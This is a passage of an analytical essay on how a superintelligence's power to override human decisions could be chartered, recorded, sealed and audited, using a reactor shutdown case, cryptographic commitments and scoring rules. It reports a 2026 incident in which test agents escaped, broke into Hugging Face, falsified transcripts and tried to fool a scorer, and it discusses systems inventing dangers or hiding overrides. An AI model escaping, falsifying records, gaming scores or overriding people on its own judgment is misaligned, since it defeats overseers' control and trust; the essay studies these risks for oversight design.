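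To keep the forum independent, neither the system nor its developer, which has a financial interest in the verdict, should choose the forum's members, control its budget or supply the software it uses to check the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane's rule against vetoes applies here too, so neither the system nor the developer should be able to block the review or change its terms once an override has begun.

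The deadlines should fit the expiry date. Under the terms in the table, the legislature would have the system's reasons for at least four days before it voted on keeping the reactors closed. An eight-week shutdown would take three renewals, and if a vote failed, the operators would get their reactors back. The data would also have to go into a sealed record at the time of the override, so that nobody could quietly change it later. The system's authority to override should also expire unless people renew it, as its role does in the arrangement Rost describes.

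Another term to settle is who receives compensation. In the 2004 scheme, the attackers pay if the review finds against them. Under that rule, the families of the 300 people who died would get nothing if the shutdown was justified, although their loss would be the same. Paying them regardless of the verdict would be fairer and would give the developer less reason to fight it. The forum could still order a further payment if the override was unjustified.

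### Overrides that people can reverse and inspect

Someone who is convinced that disaster is coming has little reason to hold back. Banta reports that Harold Koh, a legal scholar, makes this point about preventive war, arguing that a state sure of an attack does best to strike with as much force as it can. A superintelligence that was sure about the reactors might likewise close all 40 at once. A charter could require it to start with a smaller step when the danger allows.

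Suppose again that the system's 12% comes from a 30% chance that the steel is cracked and a 40% chance that cracked steel would fail within the year. It could close 10 reactors for two weeks while inspectors examined the steel, and close all 40 for eight weeks only if they found cracks. Assume that the steel is the same in every reactor, that the risk is spread evenly over the reactors and the year, and that outage deaths rise in proportion to the number of reactors closed and the time they stay closed. The expected deaths are then:

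| | Close all 40 at once | Close 10 and inspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Outages during the inspection | – | 19 |
| Accident in the other 30 reactors during the inspection | – | 69 |
| Outages during the full shutdown | 300 | 90 (30% of 300) |
| Total | 300 | 178 |

Starting small would save about 120 lives on average and provide evidence for the forum. It would be a bad idea if the system were already sure that the steel was cracked, because the two-week delay would lead to about 230 expected accident deaths and the full shutdown would still have to follow. A charter should therefore require a staged override unless the system can show that the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

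Reversibility limits the damage if the system turns out to be wrong. Operators can restart a reactor that the system has shut down, but not one it has destroyed. A reversible override can still cause permanent harm, such as deaths during the power outages that follow a shutdown.

The override should also leave the hazard open to inspection. Besides letting inspectors in before any repairs, the charter could require the operators to keep samples of the original steel and leave one vessel closed and unrepaired, so that later experts could repeat the tests. If the system had several ways to remove the danger, it would have to choose one that preserved the evidence, unless that put many more lives at risk.

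Evidence of this kind changes the incentives in Fishman and Klunover's model of a politician seeking re-election. If acting hides whether the threat was real just half the time, she acts only when the risk is above 33%. A superintelligence with similar motives would then be too reluctant to override humans, and would leave the reactors running when the risk is 12%.

The reason is that voters in the model judge her by whether the danger turned out to be real. A forum could make the same mistake after an inspection, because even if the system's estimate was perfect, there was a 70% chance that the steel was sound. The charter should say in advance that finding sound steel does not by itself make the override unjustified.

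### The case for withholding the power

Some people would conclude that if nobody can check whether an override was needed, nobody should grant the power to make one. Lister's burden of proof favors this conclusion, and so does Lee's argument about rules. Lee argues that everyone can see when someone breaks a flat ban, but a rule that permits force under certain conditions depends on controversial judgements that are open to bias, even with added procedures. Lee also warns that each preventive war makes the next one easier to excuse.

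Without a charter, any override is a violation, and people can respond to it as such. A charter lets the system claim that it followed the rules, and the forum may need months to decide whether it did. Each override that people accept could also make them less likely to question the next.

Anthropic takes a similar position on its current AI model, Claude. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to raise concerns or decline to take part rather than take drastic action on its own. Anthropic allows that Claude might be right that such an action would be good, and might even be in a position to know it. But people do not have Claude's evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. It accepts that Claude will therefore sometimes forgo a good action.

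Current audit duties would not provide the missing check. Illinois's SB 315 covers AI developers, and the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to embed in their companies would do the same. Neither was designed to judge a system with authority to override people.

Withholding the power to override can also lead to deaths. Suppose the system made many forecasts of a 12% risk, and the real risk was 0.1% whenever a forecast was wrong. Shutdowns like the one in the reactor case would then prevent more deaths than they caused as long as more than about 12% of the forecasts were right, so the system could be worth obeying even if it was wrong most of the time.

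But nobody knows what share of a superintelligence's forecasts would be right, and the calculation assumes its mistakes are honest. A system that wanted control of the power supply could invent a danger to get it, and the harm could then far exceed 300 deaths.

Banta, a critic of preventive war, accepts that one might be proportionate if the threat was close to apocalyptic and, even after a discount for uncertainty, outweighed the certain harm of the war. He would treat this as a temporary exception to the ban and not write it into the rules. A superintelligence relying on such an exception would act without a charter. With no agreed trigger, it alone would decide when the exception applied, and it would answer for its actions later with no agreed forum or deadline.

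A narrower charter would grant only powers whose use people could reverse and inspect. It might let the system shut down reactors, which people could later inspect and restart, but not destroy them or act on a danger that only it could detect. In those cases, the system could warn people and leave the decision to them. People would sometimes ignore a correct warning and suffer a catastrophe that the system could have prevented.

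## Keeping a record the system cannot rewrite

By the time the forum reviews an override, the system has had days or weeks to work out which explanation would look best. If inspectors found cracks in an unexpected part of the steel, it could claim to have suspected that part all along. The sealed record therefore has to include the system's reasons as well as its data, and the system has to complete the record before giving the first order.

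For the reactor shutdown, the record would need at least these entries:

| Entry | In the reactor case | Who else could hold evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence and its sources | Scans of the steel and pressure readings, with the instrument behind each | Plant operators |
| Forecast | A 12% chance of an accident within a year, and the steps that led to it | The forum, if the system files its forecasts there |
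| Rejected alternatives | Closing 10 reactors, lowering the pressure, warning the operators | Anyone the system consulted |
| Dissenting analyses | An engineer's estimate of 0.1% | The engineer |
| Orders | The exact commands to each of the 40 reactors | Control rooms and the grid operator |

Every entry also needs a timestamp. If the system closed all 40 reactors and only then worked out why closing 10 would not have been enough, that reason played no part in the decision.

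The system's own analysis can contain evidence against its decision. Suppose the system ran its accident model 50 times with different assumptions and got estimates between 0.1% and 12%. A record of only the highest estimate would be accurate but badly misleading, so the forum needs all 50.

### Overrides that nobody knows about

Even a perfect record is useless if nobody knows there is anything to ask about. The extreme case is the "protector god", one of the futures the physicist Max Tegmark has imagined for a world with superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* describes it as a nearly all-powerful AI that makes people happy while letting them feel in control of their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Such a system might avert catastrophes, or do great harm by mistake, without ever having to explain either.

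Nobody could hide the closure of 40 reactors, but a system could hide its part in it, for example by delaying a shipment of spare parts so that the operators had to close the reactors themselves. The charter should treat this as an override, because the system has still set aside a human decision. It should also require the system to disclose every override, whether or not anyone would have noticed it.

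Hiding some overrides may be justified, at least briefly. If the danger were a planned attack, an announcement could warn the attackers. The system could still tell the forum at once and the public later. Even a public notice with no details might reveal something if notices were rare, so the system could publish one sealed entry every hour, whether or not it had overridden anyone. Outsiders would learn nothing from the entries until someone opened them, and the system could not later deny an order it had sealed in one.

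A system could also hide an override by leaving it out of the log. Engineers could make this harder by building reactor controls that reject any command without a matching log entry. But those controls would not stop a system from overriding people by delaying shipments, so people would also have to look for unreported overrides.

### Sealing a file

Cryptographers have a standard way to fix the contents of a file without showing them to anyone, called a commitment. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. In the reactor case, a commitment would work like this:

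1. The system puts its record in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through the hash function.
3. It publishes the resulting 64 characters before it sends the first command, and keeps the file secret.
4. Later, it gives the file to the forum.
5. The forum runs the file through the same function and checks that the result matches the published characters.

If the system had since altered the file, even by adding a single digit to turn a 2% forecast into 12%, its hash would be completely different. The random number in the file stops people from guessing the rest of the contents. If the file contained only a percentage, anyone could hash every figure from 1% to 100% and see which one matched.

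The system could still cheat by sealing 100 forecasts, one for each percentage, and later opening whichever one suited it. To prevent this, the charter should require the system to number its sealed files and account for every one.

A commitment also fails if someone can find two files with the same hash. No computer seems able to do this for good hash functions, but nobody has proved that it can't be done. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, which had once been a widely used standard. A superintelligence might find a similar weakness in a function that people still trust, and could then prepare two versions of its record and choose between them later. The forum should not rely on hashes alone. If courts in several countries received encrypted copies of the whole file at the time of the override, the system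 would have to alter every copy as well.

### Timestamps and public logs

A published hash shows that the file existed by the time of publication. This proof depends on reliable evidence of the publication date, so the system should not supply that date itself. An outside service could record when it received the hash, or print the hash in a newspaper, as the company Surety began doing in the *New York Times* in 1995. Printing it gives thousands of people copies that nobody can take back.

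A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. The system could have written its justification a year earlier and waited for a chance to use it. If the file also includes something that nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's readings from sensors that other people control, the forum can tell that the system finished the file after those readings were taken.

Engineers keep many entries in order with an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them unnoticed. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Repairing that mismatch changes every later hash, so anyone who wrote down yesterday's final hash can detect the change.

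Whoever runs the log could still show one version to the forum and another to the public, so the people who follow it have to compare their latest hashes.

When the system learns that an entry was wrong, it should add a dated correction and leave the original in place. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes this point about companies revising their public accounts of an incident. A dated correction preserves the record of what they knew at first and what changed, which a silent edit would erase.

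### Keeping dangerous details secret

Some records would be dangerous to publish. A file on the reactors might show saboteurs which welds are weakest, and a file on an averted epidemic might include instructions for making the virus. Sealing such files would protect the public, but nobody could check them until someone opened them.

Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this conflict by letting someone prove a statement about a secret without revealing the secret. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* gives the example of a cryptocurrency exchange that seals its balance sheet and then sends each customer a proof about its contents. The customers learn nothing else about the balance sheet, and the exchange cannot convincingly prove a claim that contradicts it.

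*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) applies such tools to decisions that computers make about people. A tax agency that published its rule for choosing whom to audit, for example, would help tax cheats avoid an audit. The agency can instead commit to its rule in advance and later prove that it followed that rule in each case. A talk of the same name presents this "commit-and-prove" method as a source of evidence for oversight after the fact, even when all or part of the rule stays secret.

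In the reactor case, the system could commit to its sensor data and its method of calculating risk. It could then prove to the public that the method gave a risk of at least 5% on that data, without revealing where the weak welds were. This would work only if the method was a fixed calculation. The system could not give such a proof if the 12% came from a judgement that nobody could write down as a procedure.

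US courts face a similar conflict over electronic surveillance. Judges often seal surveillance orders so that suspects do not find out, and gag orders may stop technology companies from telling the people affected. One judge proposed releasing a few facts about each case on a paper cover sheet. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a cryptographic version in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to what they have done, then prove in zero knowledge that their actions are consistent with one another. They also calculate joint totals without showing each other their individual figures.

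Frankle and colleagues found that the method ran efficiently at the scale of the federal courts. They could also adjust how much information each proof released, and they suggest using the approach for other secret processes. The method was still only a proof of concept, according to Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge quoted by MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018).

Part of a charter might have to be secret, because attackers who knew the exact trigger for an override could keep their preparations just below it. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) show that someone can commit to a secret rule, apply it and later prove that they did so, without a trusted go-between. But people cannot consent to terms they have never seen, so at least their elected representatives would have to read and approve the secret part.

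Secrecy also needs an end date that the system does not control. The charter could divide the key to each sealed file among five officials, so that any three could open the file. The forum would see the contents straight away, and the public would see them after a fixed period unless the legislature voted to extend it. Instructions for making a virus might have to stay secret for ever or be destroyed. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a log that nobody can backdate and that allows "accountable deletion". With such a log, the forum could have the instructions destroyed but could not hide that it had done so.

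### Honest seals on false records

None of these methods can show that a record was true or complete when the system wrote it. If the system invents pressure readings and seals them, the hash will still match a year later. A zero-knowledge proof would also succeed, because it would show only that the invented readings led to a figure above 5%.

The best protection is evidence that the system did not produce. The plant operators could take their own pressure readings and seal them separately, and the control rooms could keep their own copies of the commands they received. To make a false record convincing, the system would then have to falsify these as well, before their owners sealed them.

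Independent copies help much less when the system omits something that concerns only its own thinking. If it calculated that closing 10 reactors would be enough and left this out, no sensor would reveal it. The computers that run the system could automatically log everything it calculates, instead of letting it choose what to record. But such a log would be enormous, and a capable system might be able to tamper with it. Both problems arose in 2026, with systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

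### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could attack software. Some of the agents (models working through tasks on their own) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass a test, and nobody had authorised them to override anyone. But the investigators, like the forum, had to work out from records what AI systems had done and why.

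OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, with their chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work.

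The researchers could reconstruct the main events from these records. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers could also follow how agents divided up the work, and they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them.

OpenAI picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and they covered only about 30% of the activity in the attack. The researchers received a nearly complete set in mid-August, a month after the attack ended, and only then discovered that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. A charter that gives the system three days to hand over its data would work only if a complete record already existed, and the forum should get all of it rather than a selection.

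Even the larger set had gaps. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time. Machine resets had erased the records of some activity, and some transcripts seemed to end early. Wijk and colleagues think they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board's messages, but could not rule it out. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights that would have let them delete messages. If someone outside OpenAI had kept a running chain of hashes for the board, the researchers could have checked.

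Hashes would not have helped with the falsified transcripts. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, the agent appeared to run one command but had arranged for the transcript to show a different result. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" seemed to print "SPOOFTEST" instead. The entry was already false when it was recorded, so hashing it would have preserved a falsehood. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments, but they could have missed subtler ones.

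Agents also tried to rewrite existing entries in their transcripts, but the researchers found no successful attempt. The agents could edit log files on their own machines, but a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts. This is the best evidence from the incident for keeping a system's record where the system cannot edit it.

OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident (2026) that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two reports may be about different logs, but a forum would have to establish whether they are before relying on either.

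Hugging Face's records helped connect an attack on the company to OpenAI's agents, because they matched what OpenAI had found. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after the attack, and its investigators had come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

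None of the agents alerted a human, though the researchers found from the transcripts that between three and six had considered it. A duty to disclose overrides would be weak if it relied on the system to report itself.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI now has automated monitors that read chains of thought, and it claims that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A record may be useful only after the harm is done unless someone has to read it and can act on it.

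The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on AI to read most of them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have caught it. A forum would face a worse version of this problem if only the superintelligence could summarise its own record. Even with an honest summary, people might not be able to follow its reasons.

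OpenAI also limited the investigation to a period that left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, a worry that a forum with a legal right to the records would not have.

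### Written reasons and actual reasons

The two reports give different explanations for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, the same explanation Fortune (2026) gave in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The chains of thought contain evidence for both motives. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of them, and the solutions or transcripts for about 30%. These figures are rough because an AI made the classifications and the researchers had no time to check them closely. But they suggest that a forum may not be able to identify one clear motive even from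 a nearly complete record.

It is also uncertain how far anyone can trust what a model writes about its reasons. Some agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task and then joined it, and others planned in writing how to falsify their transcripts. A search for agents that had doctored their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. The agents may have been this open because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, so they may not have learned to tailor them to a reader.

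A superintelligence writing a record for a forum would know who was going to read it. Even without any wish to deceive, models can leave out what influenced them. Researchers have put a hint in a question and found that a model used it without mentioning it in its reasoning. As of late 2026, a chain of thought is useful evidence of a model's reasons, especially when the model admits to something in it, but those reasons may be harmful even if the chain of thought looks harmless.

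Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations directly. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular concepts, and can sometimes trace how it arrived at a short answer. They cannot yet identify all the reasons behind a long, complicated decision, or be sure that they have missed nothing.

A forum could also test the system's stated reasons if the record included a frozen copy of the system from the day of the override. The forum could give the copy the same data without the scans of the steel. If the copy still ordered the shutdown, the cracks were probably not the real reason. The researchers at OpenAI could not try this with the model behind most of the attack, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. METR wants inquiries to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and The Decoder's *After Hugging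 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Running such an experiment on a superintelligence would mean switching on a second one, which might recognise the test and give whatever answer protected the first.

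## Checking the system's forecasts when acting on them prevents the outcome

A sealed record shows what the system forecast, and a frozen copy might show why it acted, but a sincere forecast can still be a bad one. People usually judge a forecaster by comparing its forecasts with what happened. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 12% of the days when it gives a 12% chance of rain, and its other figures match the observed frequencies equally well.

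A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. One of the most common, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the gap between that number and the forecast. The result is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose the system believes that the reactors have a 12% chance of an accident, and the operators keep them running for the year. The penalty it can expect depends on the chance it reports:

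| Chance reported | Penalty if there is an accident | Penalty if there is none | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1200 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1105 |
| 12% | 0.7744 | 0.0144 | 0.1056 |
| 60% | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.3360 |

If the penalty is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, a system that believes the chance of catastrophe is 12% does best by reporting 12%. Such a rule is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Some rules that look reasonable don't have this property. For example, if the penalty were the gap itself, the system's expected penalty would be 0.21 for reporting 12% and only 0.12 for reporting 0%, so it would do best by reporting no danger at all.

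### Forecasts that never resolve

A forecast can be scored only against an outcome. The charter lets the system act once the risk reaches 5%. If it always does so, only its forecasts below 5% can be scored. Its record could then be flawless even if every forecast that led to an override was badly wrong.

If the forum left the unresolved forecasts out of the score, it would reward lying. Suppose the system estimates the risk at 3%. If it reports 3%, the reactors keep running and its expected penalty is about 0.03. If it reports 12% and shuts them down, nobody scores the forecast and the penalty is zero.

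Awarding points instead of penalties reverses the incentive. If a perfect forecast earns one point and an unresolved one earns nothing, a system that believes the risk is 12% would do better to report 4.9%, leave the reactors running and earn about 0.89 points on average.

The economist Robin Hanson's 1999 proposal for decision markets has the same flaw. Experts in such a market forecast the result of each option, but they are scored only on their forecasts for the option the decision maker takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

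Experts earn points by improving on the market's forecast. If this expert is honest, the company invests in wind, whose forecast she has not improved, and she scores zero. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and she can expect to gain two-ninths of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

### Honest scores require a lottery

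In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for an expert if the forecast fully determines the decision maker's choice. Chen and colleagues found that in a market with many experts, a scoring rule can do so only if the decision maker takes every option with some probability above zero, including the ones that look worst. With a single expert there are exceptions, but a tiny change in the forecast can always restore the requirement.

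The decision maker then divides the ordinary score by the probability of the option taken:

score = ordinary score ÷ probability of taking that option

Suppose people leave the reactors running in 1% of the cases where the system calls for a shutdown, and multiply the Brier penalty by 100 in those cases. The expected penalty is then the same as if the ordinary penalty were imposed every time, so the system again does best by reporting what it believes. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be graded.

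For the reactors, a 1% lottery would cause an expected 24 deaths each time (1% × 12% × 20,000) and prevent only 3 from the outages. If the lottery ruled out a shutdown, officials would have to announce that they had a credible warning of a disaster and were going to ignore it to keep the forecaster honest. Few would do so. Chen and colleagues themselves call a promise to follow such a lottery "possibly noncredible", and *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) treats random choice as an obstacle even for decisions about loans and construction projects.

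A one-in-a-million lottery would sacrifice almost no lives in expectation, but people would have to multiply the penalty by a million, and they may have no penalty that large to impose on a superintelligence. The lottery gives the system a reason to be honest, but the forum would hardly ever get evidence that it was. With one override a year, even the 1% lottery would produce a scored forecast only about once a century.

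The result also assumes that the expert does not care which option people take. A system trying to gain control of the power supply might accept a bad score to get it.

Some designs avoid the lottery by having the decision maker ask a single expert to recommend an option and pay the expert according to the outcome. If the forum penalised the system for every death, whether from outages or accidents, the system would do best to recommend a shutdown whenever the risk was above 1.5%, the point at which expected accident deaths equal the 300 deaths from outages. That might produce good decisions, but the forum still could not tell whether the risk had reached the 5% trigger, because 300 people would die in the outages whether the risk was 2% or 12%.

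*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) deals with forecasts that change what people do. One of its methods uses the same weighting, which again works only if every option could be chosen. Another subtracts an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was, so that a forecaster gains nothing by steering people towards outcomes that are easy to predict. In the reactor case, this could remove the reward for exaggerating a 3% risk, but it could not penalize the exaggeration, because there would still be no outcome to compare with the claim.

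### What inspectors will find in the steel

Some of the forecasts behind an override can still be checked. For example, if the system gave a 30% chance that the steel was cracked, an inspection can show whether it was, even after a shutdown.

The charter could require the system to seal detailed forecasts before the inspection, such as which welds have cracks, how deep the cracks are and how much strain a sample will take before it breaks. One override might produce several hundred such forecasts, and an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule can be used for all of them. The inspectors should not see the forecasts beforehand, because they might then look hardest where the system predicted cracks.

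Hundreds of forecasts about one batch of steel are weaker evidence of the system's accuracy than hundreds of independent forecasts, because a single mistake about how the steel was made could make them all wrong. The 30% forecast resolves only once for the whole design, and either a yes or a no is compatible with it. The forum needs forecasts about many different hazards to check whether the system's 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time.

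Engineers can partly check the system's other figure, the 40% chance that cracked steel would fail within the year. They can put samples under a simulated year of pressure and compare the growth of the cracks with the system's prediction. But the outcome in a reactor also depends on pumps, operators and luck, which these tests leave out.

### Cases left alone on purpose

People can also decline to act on some forecasts when little is at stake. Suppose the system gives each of 24 water pumps a 12% chance of breaking within a year, and a broken pump would only stop work for an afternoon. The operators leave all 24 alone. If the forecasts are right and the pumps fail independently, the chance that none breaks is 0.88^24, or about 4.7%. Statisticians commonly reject a claim when the result would have less than a 5% chance if the claim were true, so a year without a broken pump would count against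 the 12% forecasts. With 23 pumps, the chance would be about 5.3%, just above the 5% threshold.

This would not show that the risk was below the trigger. If each pump had a 5% chance of breaking, all 24 would survive the year about 29% of the time. Rejecting a 5% risk by the same standard would take 59 surviving pumps.

The result can still change a judge's estimate substantially, whereas a year without a catastrophe after an override barely changes it. Suppose the only possibilities are 12% and 0.1%, and the judge considers them equally likely at first. If all 24 pumps are unbroken, the probability that the 12% figure is correct falls to under 5%. If at least one is broken, it rises to about 98%.

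The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 12% is instead the chance that all the pumps share a defect that would break every one of them. Then 24 unbroken pumps are no more informative than one, and the operators would see 24 unbroken pumps 88% of the time. The cases must also be comparable, so the forum could not mix pumps with power lines unless the system used the same methods for both. Someone other than the system should choose the cases at random after it has filed its forecasts, so that it cannot take more care over the forecasts that will be checked.

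If the 12% was right, running the same test on 24 groups of reactors like those in the reactor case would kill about 50,000 more people in expectation than shutting them all down. Holdout cases, the ones researchers leave alone, therefore have to be small.

### Warnings that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a different way to get honest forecasts of events that a warning might change. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

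1. People ask a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as whether a reactor will have an accident within a year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random process decides whether to erase the answer before anyone reads it.
3. If it does, an automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
4. If it doesn't, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer.

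The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is what happens, o is the oracle's answer, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased unread and 0 otherwise. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, its best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads it. An answer of 12% would therefore mean a 12% chance of an accident *if the warning went unread*, and people could act on it without making it false.

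Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network was predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so its error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the published ones, as the design intends.

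A real disaster might follow an erased warning. If the process erased 1% of answers, the expected number of deaths in the reactor case would be 24, the same as in the lottery. Erasure would be easier to carry out than the lottery, because nobody would have to ignore a warning they had read. But people would have to avoid asking a second oracle after an erasure, since the first oracle's forecast would then take the second's warning into account. The system that shuts down reactors would also have to be separate from the oracle, or the oracle could act on the erased answer.

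*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) confines the erasures to the model of the world that the system uses for planning, so no real warning goes unread. But the forum then gets no real outcomes from erased cases and has to trust that model. Real erasures make more sense for questions like the one about the pumps, where an unread warning means losing an afternoon's work.

### Forecasters who score one another

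When no outcome is available, people can compare forecasts with one another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) splits skilled forecasters into two separate groups and rewards them for predicting the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to research the question carefully and aim for the truth can best predict its answer by doing the same.

They tested this with 1,284 members of the public on questions that did resolve, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group expected a prize for good Brier scores, another expected one for estimates close to those of a panel of experts (reciprocal scoring), and a control group knew that nobody would score them. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal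 scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

The researchers then asked two teams of a dozen top forecasters to estimate US deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. Counterfactual questions like these and the forum's have to be worded carefully. Someone who believes that mask mandates save lives might still predict more deaths in a year with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when an outbreak is bad. Karger and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if a policy began immediately and nothing else changed. The forum should likewise ask what the risk would be if the reactors kept running in their present condition. Otherwise forecasters might assume that the reactors would keep running only if an inspection had found nothing wrong.

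*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for extreme risks, where forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right. But Karger and colleagues admit that the method is "not knave-proof". Friends on different teams could agree on their answers beforehand, and a forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't has a reason to ignore it.

Their remedy for the second problem is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. A large team would not help if a superintelligence noticed something in the steel that no human could find. Reciprocal scoring would then reward it for predicting the humans' mistake. Scoring it against copies of itself would not solve this, since the copies could share its errors or its motives for lying.

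A related method, peer prediction, may suit a weak forum better. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a language model's answer by how much it helps a second model, the "expert", predict other models' answers. The score is the logarithm of the probability the expert assigns to another model's answer after seeing the first model's answer, minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned before. Informative, honest answers tend to raise that probability, and the expert does not need to know which answer is correct.

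The expert could also be much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer prediction scores from an expert with only 135 million. The retraining restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. When they asked models to judge answers directly, the judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the gap widened.

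These results come from questions with known answers, mostly in exam subjects, not from forecasts. The proofs cover a participant that lies alone, not several that collude, and in the retraining experiment only one of the four models supplying answers was instructed to deceive. A forum could use the method to compare the system with AI models from rival developers. The comparison would be a poor check if all the models had learned the same mistake from similar data, or if the other models had an incentive to agree with the system.

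### How good AI forecasters have become

In 2025, good human forecasters still had a clear lead over AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model it tested and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By July 2026, several AI systems had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

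Some dispute that AI has caught up with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new models with human forecasts from 2024, though Good Judgment sells human forecasting and so has an interest in the answer. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens the tournament wins to "exhibition results".

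Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looks at the part of ForecastBench where forecasters see a prediction market's price before answering. None of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, clearly beat that price. When a forecaster has a good record, a forum should therefore check what its forecasts added to the information it already had. The forum should also count only forecasts made before the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of parity based on already resolved questions, because information about the answers can leak into the test.

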